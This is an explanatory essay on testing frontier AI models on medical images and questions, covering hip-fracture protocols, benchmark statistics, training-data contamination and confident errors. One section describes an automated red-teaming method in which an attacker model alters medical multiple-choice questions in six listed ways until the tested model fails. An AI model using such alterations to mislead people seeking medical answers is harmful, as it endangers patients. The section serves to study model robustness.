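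False leads usually come from the edit itself. Erasing a chest drain from an X-ray may leave a smudge or remove part of the lung's edge, which is real evidence of pneumothorax. The program that generates fully synthetic images may also have learned the same associations as the model under test. If most of its training images of pneumothorax had drains, it may draw a drain whenever it draws the disease. A failure on an edited or synthetic image is therefore most convincing if the model also fails on real images with the same feature.

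### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) automated the process for written medical questions in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, which appeared in *Nature Health* in July 2026. The study doesn't cover images, which the researchers list as a priority for future work.

They began with multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly. Another model, acting as the attacker, could alter a question in six ways:

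- replace the correct option with a statement such as "none of the options are correct"
- reverse the question, for example by asking which treatment is not the best
- add more wrong options that resemble the right one
- add irrelevant details, such as a relative's illness
- add a misleading hint, such as a colleague's mistaken opinion
- insert an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48 °C, along with an option to point it out.

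If the model still answered correctly, the attacker reviewed the conversation and tried another alteration or a combination, for up to five rounds. It started from the original question each time so that distortions would not build up.

The attacker overturned a median of 94% of correct answers across 16 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier. The most resistant model, o4-mini, still failed on 69% of its questions. Reversing the question was the most effective single alteration, with an average failure rate of 60%. On open-ended health questions, where the attacker had only one attempt, the six best models failed more than 70% of the time.

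The search stops as soon as it finds a failure, so the 94% is not an error rate for ordinary questions. A model with an independent 43% chance of failing an altered question in each round would fail at least once in five rounds 94% of the time (1 − 0.57⁵). With a 10% chance per round, it would still fail at least once 41% of the time. MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), an article from a Munich research centre to which several of the researchers belong, describes the tests as realistic scenarios. That description fits the tests that add irrelevant remarks about a relative, but it doesn't fit those that ask which treatments are not the best, because patients rarely ask that.

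Some failures may also come from faulty questions. Two physicians checked samples of the altered questions and judged 96% of the reversed ones valid, but only 86% of those with added options. Faulty questions are likely to be more common among the failures than among the questions overall. For example, if a model failed 40% of the valid questions with added options and 90% of the faulty ones, the faulty ones would make up 14% of the questions with added options but 27% of the failures on them.

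An attacker could vary an image's crop and brightness, the prompt's wording and the patient history to look for a wrong diagnosis. It would be hard to know the right answer after each change. Brightening an X-ray can hide a hairline fracture, and mirroring it makes a broken left hip appear as a broken right hip. Pan and colleagues could design text changes with a known effect on the answer, but a radiologist would need to check many image changes.

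### A worked protocol for hip fractures on X-ray

The 2022 hip-fracture study is a useful guide for a hospital that wants to know which hip fractures a frontier model will miss on its emergency department X-rays, although the study tested a specialised classifier. That classifier had an AUC of 0.994 on 400 X-rays, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, and only further testing revealed its weaknesses.

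The testers begin by fixing the model version, image size and prompt. The prompt should ask for the side and location of any fracture, so that a model doesn't get credit for "yes" when it has noticed the wrong thing. They then list the traps and choose a control for each:

| Trap | Why a model might fail | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Undisplaced fracture of the femoral neck | The outline of the bone barely changes | Displaced fracture at the same site |
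| Paget's disease or a deformed femoral head | The bone looks abnormal with or without a fracture | Ordinary bone, same fracture status |
| Metal implant | Metal hides part of the bone | No implant, same fracture status |
| Two fractures | The model may stop after finding one | Only the more obvious fracture |
| Fracture confirmed only by CT or MRI | The X-ray may show no sign of it | Similar patient with a normal CT or MRI |

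Published work supports several of these choices. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning System* that undisplaced femoral-neck fractures are often hard to detect on ordinary X-rays, especially in elderly patients. In the 2022 study, the classifier misread three of six hips with Paget's disease or a severely deformed femoral head, compared with 2.5% of all 400 X-rays. Images with implants are worth testing because that study excluded them, which removed 27% of the hip images from its archive, and a frontier model will receive such images unless someone filters them out.

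Testers can't predict every kind of case a model will misread. The same classifier also missed an obviously displaced fracture, possibly because the broken pieces happened to form a smooth curve like that of an intact hip. Testers should therefore also run the model on images from a few hundred consecutive patients and examine every error. At the study's fracture rate of 14%, 400 hip images would include about 56 fractures.

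If time is short, the testers can rank the traps by how serious an error would be and how often it might occur, as Liu and colleagues suggest. The hip-fracture study scored both from 1 to 4. The scores only set priorities and don't measure safety.

Every case needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the X-ray alone. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues combined X-ray reports, later CT or MRI scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. Surgery confirmed 91.4% of the 640 fractures in their main test collection. Patients without a diagnosed fracture need follow-up too. The study cites evidence that up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture need further imaging after an inconclusive X-ray, and that about a third of these have a fracture. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* puts the second figure at about 40%. A hospital that treated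 the first X-ray report as the truth would count patients with missed fractures as healthy and penalise a model that found them.

Some hip fractures found on CT or MRI may be invisible on the X-ray. A radiologist who has seen the CT or MRI scan should therefore record whether the X-ray shows any sign of the fracture, and the testers should report visible and invisible cases separately. A model that misses an invisible fracture has not misread the X-ray, but it could still be dangerous for the model to call the hip definitely healthy.

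Before running the model, the testers randomly divide the patients into a search set and a locked set, keeping all images of one patient in the same set. They then submit only the cases in the search set, five times each in separate conversations, and record whether the model is wrong every time or only sometimes. With 60 patients, the sample size is still 60, even though each case is submitted five times.

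The testers also need to run the same histories and wording without the images. If an 84-year-old can't stand after a fall and has one leg shorter than the other, the model may guess "fracture" from the history alone.

A model can look better or worse depending on which human readers it is compared with. In the 2022 study, radiologists with high-quality diagnostic monitors reached an AUC of 0.969, other radiologists with ordinary monitors reached 0.943, and doctors who were not radiologists reached 0.902. A hospital that wants to help emergency doctors at night should test those doctors under their usual conditions, and include radiologists to show what a careful reader can see. The scoring of doubtful answers also affects the comparison. The AUC of the radiologists with diagnostic monitors rose to 0.985 when the researchers counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as positive.

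The testers compare how much accuracy the model and the human readers lose on each trap. They then write down which weaknesses they suspect, and how large they expect them to be, before opening the locked set. Smaller effects require more cases. About 15 patients in each group would usually be enough to confirm an error rate of 50% with Paget's disease against 2.5% without it. Distinguishing 20% from 5% would take about 75 in each group. If abnormal bones are as common as in the 2022 study, at six in 400, finding 75 such hips would mean searching about 5,000 images.

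Some of the confirmation cases should come from another hospital. The classifier's sensitivity fell from 95.5% in Adelaide to 75.0% on 40 fractures from Stanford, although its AUC hardly changed. Lowering the threshold raised the sensitivity to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. A frontier model that answers in words has no such threshold. The testers could tell it to report even slight suspicions, but the new prompt may change other answers too, so they would need to test it on another set of unused cases.

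## Why the limit of competence is hard to locate as models improve

A search like the one for hip fractures finds the failures of one version of a model. Developers replace their models every few months, so a hospital that has just confirmed which fractures a model misses may soon be using its successor. The new model will probably catch some of those fractures, but it may misread X-rays that the old one read correctly. It is hard to measure how far the limit has moved, partly because of this turnover and partly because most tests are too small or too selective to show it.

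### Scores from one model generation to the next

When Datta and colleagues published Radiology's Last Exam in September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, had scored 30% on its 50 cases. On 20 November, they reported that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51% on the same private cases, with the same prompt and marking scheme. In a case of acute appendicitis, GPT-5's reasoning had alternated between Crohn's disease and intussusception, in which one piece of bowel slides into the next, and its final answer was intussusception. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified the swollen appendix, described the inflamed fat around it and ruled out several similar conditions by name.

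Models had earlier improved on the "Case of the Day" quiz of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a study that used 76 questions from the 2023 meeting and 95 from the 2024 meeting. Two senior radiologists also answered the 2024 questions.

| Reader | 2023 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 41% |
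| OpenAI o1 | 62% | 59% |
| Senior radiologists | | 58% and 66% |

GPT-4 scored about the same in both years, so the questions were probably about equally hard, and o1's lead reflects a better model. o1's score did not differ significantly from either radiologist's, but a test of 95 questions could miss a real gap of several points. The study appeared on 12 August 2025 and referred to GPT-5 as a future model, but Datta and colleagues tested GPT-5 that same day.

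Other studies lag much further behind. Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026), a news article in Arabic, describes an October 2026 study of GPT-5, which was then 14 months old. The model missed 83 of 170 wrist fractures and had a specificity of 70.5%. These results are useful evidence about GPT-5, but a patient who uploads an X-ray today will probably get a newer model, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents two successors. Developers' own documents provide little of the missing evidence. The health chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a general test of health answers and simulated mental-health conversations, but no test on medical images.

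Three studies from November 2026 include results for the newest models on medical images. The broadest is *Sage-Med* (2026), in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory compares its own medical model with 77 others. On 15 sets of questions, each about one type of image or part of the body, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 53%. Among older models, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 47%, but GPT-5.4 averaged 54%. Gemini 4 Argon correctly answered 83% of a set of questions about changes between chest X-rays.

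*CHD-Bench* (Krishnan P, Vasu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 247 CT and MRI scans of hearts with up to nine birth defects each. The models could scroll through the slices and rotate a 3D view. Gemini 4 Argon did best, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with an average F1 score of 0.56 across three collections. On one collection, its sensitivity averaged 72% across the types of defect, compared with 91% for clinicians.

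The most worrying results come from *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which paired each of 40 real chest X-rays with two computer-generated photographs of the same imaginary person. One photograph shows a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggests, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox beside a lung infection that chickenpox can cause. The other shows something similar but usually harmless, such as acne. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had to describe what they saw. When given only the usually harmless photographs, in 25% to 37.5% of cases they reported a serious abnormality that was not there. With the X-ray added, the rate rose to between 45% and 57.5%. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish when it saw only the photograph. When it also saw an X-ray with fluid around both lungs, it described the same nails as thickened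 and discoloured, which would fit a rare disease called yellow nail syndrome.

### What 50 cases can distinguish

Gemini 3 Pro's 51% on Radiology's Last Exam was 25.5 points out of 50. If we treat it as a simple proportion p of n cases, with z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 38% to 64%.

The interval includes the trainees' 45%, so this score alone doesn't establish that the model outperformed them. Half marks make the true interval slightly narrower, but hardly enough to exclude 45%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 51% and 45% would require two separate samples of about 1,100 cases each.

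The trainees' score is in doubt because it doesn't match the results Datta and colleagues published for them by image type or by body system. The results by body system average 55%. If the trainees scored about 55%, Gemini 3 Pro's 51% was below their level in November 2025, and the announcement that it had surpassed them was premature.

Comparing two readers case by case measures the difference between them more precisely than comparing their totals. Some cases are harder than others for every reader, and this variation widens the confidence interval around each total without helping to show which reader is better. A paired comparison counts only the cases that one reader gets right and the other gets wrong. If the readers are equally good, each should be right on about half of these.

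Suppose an old model gets 15 of 50 cases right and a new one gets 25. The new model might have kept all 15 and added 10, which would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good (p ≈ 0.002). Or it might have gained 17 cases and lost 7, which is weaker evidence of progress (p ≈ 0.06) and means seven new errors that a user of the old model would not expect. Datta and colleagues used paired tests in their original study but published only totals for the November rerun.

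*Trick-or-Treat* shows the benefit of a paired test with real data. GPT-6 Astra invented a serious finding in 15 of the 40 mismatched photographs when it saw the photograph alone, and in 23 when it also saw the X-ray. The 95% intervals, 23 to 54% and 41 to 73%, overlap widely, and a test that treated the results as two separate groups would give a p value of about 0.07. Banerjee and colleagues used McNemar's test, which pairs the two results for each photograph, and found p = 0.02. That value corresponds to nine photographs that the model misread only with the X-ray and one that it misread only without it.

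### Cases that an earlier model failed

People who want to show a model's weakness tend to collect images it got wrong. A test made of these images exaggerates the weakness and makes the next model's progress look larger than it is.

Suppose an older model misreads 300 of 1,000 X-rays. Its successor misreads 200, including 100 that the older model read correctly and 100 that both models misread. Overall accuracy has risen from 70% to 80%. But a tester who tested only on the older model's 300 failures would see accuracy rise from 0% to 67% and miss the 100 new errors.

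Even an unchanged model would seem to improve on a test made up of cases it had failed, because its answers vary from run to run. On Radiology's Last Exam, the agreement between GPT-5's marks on different runs had a kappa of 0.64. At an accuracy of 30%, and with each answer marked either right or wrong, this implies that GPT-5 would get about 11% of its failed cases right on a second attempt.

ClinEdge has a milder form of the problem, since some of its wrong options came from earlier systems' answers, and those systems may be more likely to choose them than newer ones are. Radiologists supplied the cases in Radiology's Last Exam and did not select them by model performance, so the problem does not affect the rise from 30% to 51%. However, Datta and colleagues illustrate the rise with the appendicitis case, which GPT-5 had missed, but give no example of a case that GPT-5 got right and Gemini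 3 Pro got wrong.

A fairer comparison would include a random sample of the cases the old model read correctly and a sample of those it misread. The tester could then count the errors the new model corrected and the ones it introduced, and weight each group by its share of all cases.

### Public cases in training data

A model may also improve on a test because its developers trained it on the test cases. If a model has memorised 10% of the cases and reads 60% of the others correctly, it scores 64%, and the extra four points look like progress. Older tests distort the measured limit more, because their cases have had more time to spread into training data.

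The RSNA quiz results show no clear sign of memorisation. A model that had memorised the 2023 answers should do better on those questions than on the 2024 ones, but o1 scored only three points higher on the 2023 questions and GPT-4 two points higher. But the margin of error for o1's difference is about 15 points either way, so some memorisation could still have occurred.

Gemini 4 Argon's results on heart scans fit memorisation better but don't prove it. Its F1 score was 0.63 on both public collections and 0.43 on the private one. The three collections cover different defects, so the private scans may have been harder. Krishnan P and colleagues also removed case identifiers and clinical information, which would make it harder for a model to connect a scan with a remembered diagnosis.

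Contamination matters for specialised models too. *Sage-Med* describes a model trained on more than 200 public datasets and tested largely on public benchmarks. On one set of liver ultrasound images, it scored 99.8%, compared with 72.8% for ClinFusion-8B, another medical model. The difference could come from better reading of ultrasound, or from training on images from the same source. The model also beat GPT-6.2 Sol by 57.7% to 51.2% on private tests from 14 hospitals and institutions. This is better evidence of real ability, but the training data also included more than 100 private collections, and the model's developers ran the comparison.

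Private cases lose some of their protection each time someone tests a model on them. For Radiology's Last Exam, testers turned off data sharing, used temporary chats where possible and deleted their conversations. A reverse image search could find copies on the open web but couldn't show whether a developer had licensed the same image from a hospital or a publisher.

### Failure as the only evidence of an unfamiliar image

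When a closed frontier model misreads an image, the common explanation that the image was out-of-distribution is usually a guess. The chapter on data and training in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is about one page long, far too short to list the medical images the model has seen. Outsiders may therefore infer from the error itself that the image was unlike the training data.

That inference makes the explanation circular. If "out-of-distribution" means only that the model failed, then by definition models fail on all out-of-distribution images and no others. No experiment could contradict that claim, and it could not help a hospital predict which images the model will misread.

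Researchers can test the claim if they decide which images are unusual before they run the model. Mayer and colleagues did this with unusual anatomy, such as fused kidneys, and GPT-5's error rate nearly tripled. A disease's rarity among patients is a less reliable criterion. In RadM-Bench's teaching cases, models did better on rare diseases than on common ones, perhaps because journals and teaching collections show many rare cases.

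The date of an image is a clearer criterion, since a model can't have trained on a scan made after its training ended. But a new image can still resemble the training images in every way that matters. The photographs in *Trick-or-Treat* were new when the researchers generated them, though a model has probably trained on many pictures of acne.

The limit of a model's competence would be easier to locate if developers disclosed more about their training data. *Sage-Med* breaks down its training data by image type and body part, and reports that tissue slides, MRI and CT are the most common types. With figures like these, outsiders could check whether errors become more frequent where training images are scarce. They would still need to decide how similar a training image must be to a test image to count as preparation for it.

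### One model with several scores

A model's score can vary with how it is run. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% in a single run in Google AI Studio, a web tool, but averaged 57% through the API with a high reasoning setting. GPT-5 did slightly worse through the API than on the web. These differences may partly be chance, but Gemini 3 Pro's two scores are six points apart, as far as its web score is from the trainees' 45%.

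The tools around a model can matter more than its settings. Krishnan P and colleagues compared static views of the heart with an interactive examination, in which a model could make up to 75 requests to move through the scan, measure structures or cut away tissue. Interaction raised the F1 score by 4 to 20 points. Removing the 3D view or the coloured outlines of the heart chambers lowered the average by only one point, so most of the benefit probably came from letting the model choose its own slices. A study that used only static views would have placed the same model's limit much lower.

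Reasoning doesn't reliably help models interpret images. In *Sage-Med*, eight general models with reasoning averaged 48.1% on 22 tests of image perception, while 21 general models without it averaged 47.6%. These were mostly different models, so the comparison is rough. Four pairs of Qwen3-VL models, each pair matched in size, give a closer comparison. The reasoning version did better on medical knowledge and reasoning but worse on two broad groups of image questions.

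Scores also depend on how researchers treat unusable answers. In the wrist study that Arab48 describes, GPT-5 gave unclear answers for 26 of 396 X-rays, and the researchers left these out of the main analysis. Its accuracy on the remaining 370 was 61.6%, but it would be 57.6% overall if the unclear answers were counted as wrong. Either choice is defensible, but two studies that choose differently could report a change between models when none has occurred.

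### Average accuracy and dangerous errors

Even a real rise in accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer of the errors that hurt patients. In a December 2026 report, *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology*, Yesil claims that larger models, longer inputs and more computation improve average diagnostic accuracy but raise the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. Yesil cites a paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, and the description of that paper matches a May 2026 preprint by Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*.

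That study tested text, not images. Wind and colleagues gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology, with any findings described in words. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. The researchers counted a harmful error as dangerously overconfident if the model gave nearly the same answer each time they repeated the question. They then varied the information that accompanied the question:

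| Information supplied | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| One set of retrieved text | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Explanation by a clinician who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The multi-step search raised accuracy by 4.6 points over the question alone but left the rate of dangerously overconfident errors at 8.0%. Because there were fewer errors in total, the share that were dangerous rose from about 30% to 37%. This supports the narrower claim that accuracy can rise without a fall in dangerous errors, but not Yesil's claim of a general increase in them, because no method in the table produced more than the question alone. The rate rose only between simple retrieval and the multi-step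 search.

The study provides even less evidence about model size, because its models also differ in training and design. Wind and colleagues call this part of the analysis descriptive. They report that the supplied information explains 43% of the variation in accuracy and the model family only 9%. But each family contains models of several sizes, so differences between large and small models in the same family fall mostly into the unexplained 42%. The 43% figure is also high partly because some models received an explanation written to support the right answer.

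Across models and conditions, each extra percentage point of accuracy was associated with a 0.4-point increase in confidence in wrong answers. Better models made fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones were harder to recognise. Wind and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for images.

*Trick-or-Treat* offers some evidence that a model's average error rate can fall while its readings get worse for some patients. For GPT-6 Astra, adding the X-ray reduced errors of any kind from 15% to 2.5% when the two images pointed to the same disease, but raised them from 40% to 57.5% when they did not. If 10% of patients had mismatched images, the overall error rate would fall from 17.5% to 8%. It would fall as long as mismatched patients made up less than about 42% of the group. The study did not measure confidence.

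RadLE 2.0 tested models at only one point in time, so it can't show whether confident errors are becoming less common. The Decoder reports that Grok 4.5 makes up answers more often than its predecessor despite having more knowledge, but that finding is not specific to medicine.

### A shrinking list or a lasting weakness

The remaining failures allow two readings. They may be a list of unrelated gaps, such as a rare fracture or an unfamiliar scanner, that larger models and more training images will gradually close. Or many of them may share a cause, a weakness in grounding that lets expectation or other information override the image. In that case new models would know more diseases but still misread images that contradict the rest of the evidence. The readings predict different results:

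| Test | Shrinking list | Lasting weakness in grounding |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of a kind that older models misread | Errors become rare | Errors become rare only where the context supports the right answer |
| Images that conflict with the history or another image | Errors fall about as fast as on other images | Errors stay common while other scores approach 100% |
| More training images of one disease | The model recognises it in any context | The model still misses or invents it when the context is misleading |
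| A larger model of the same design | Image scores rise steadily | Text scores rise much more than image scores |

The rise in scores on Radiology's Last Exam supports the view that the list of failures is shrinking, because those cases had no patient history from which a model could guess. *Sage-Med* also supports this view. It reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 64% on a test of drawing a box around a target in a medical image, while seven other reasoning models averaged 8%. Older models had also placed their boxes badly on children's wrist X-rays, which Haupt and colleagues attributed to a structural limitation of vision encoders. If GPT-6.2 Sol does as well on private images, poor localisation was not a permanent limit of multimodal models.

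Other results in *Sage-Med* suggest a lasting weakness with images. In ten model families, the largest member beat the smallest by 9.9 points on text questions but by only 4.3 on image questions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a larger model may have a bigger language component but much the same vision encoder. The small gain on image questions would then show only that the developers had not enlarged the part that processes images.

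Drawing a box correctly also doesn't prove that a model relies on that region when it makes a diagnosis. *Trick-or-Treat* comes closer to testing this, and its results fit the second reading. All three models described many details correctly when shown only a photograph, but changed their descriptions to fit the X-ray when shown both. Some of these changes may be defensible, though describing nail polish as diseased nails is harder to defend. A red mark on the side of the body, for example, is more likely to be a bruise if the X-ray suggests an injury. Without doctors' answers to the same pairs, it is unclear how often a careful reader would make the same mistake.

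The evidence so far suggests that recognition and localisation are improving quickly, but it doesn't suggest that models have become less likely to misread an image to fit its context. Banerjee and colleagues tested three models of the same generation, so their results can't show a trend. Running GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and later models on newly generated pairs would show whether there is one, if the test were large enough. If two generations gave different results on 30% of the photographs, detecting a fall in the rate of invented findings from 57.5% to 45% would take about 150 mismatched pairs, nearly four times as many as *Trick-or-Treat* has.
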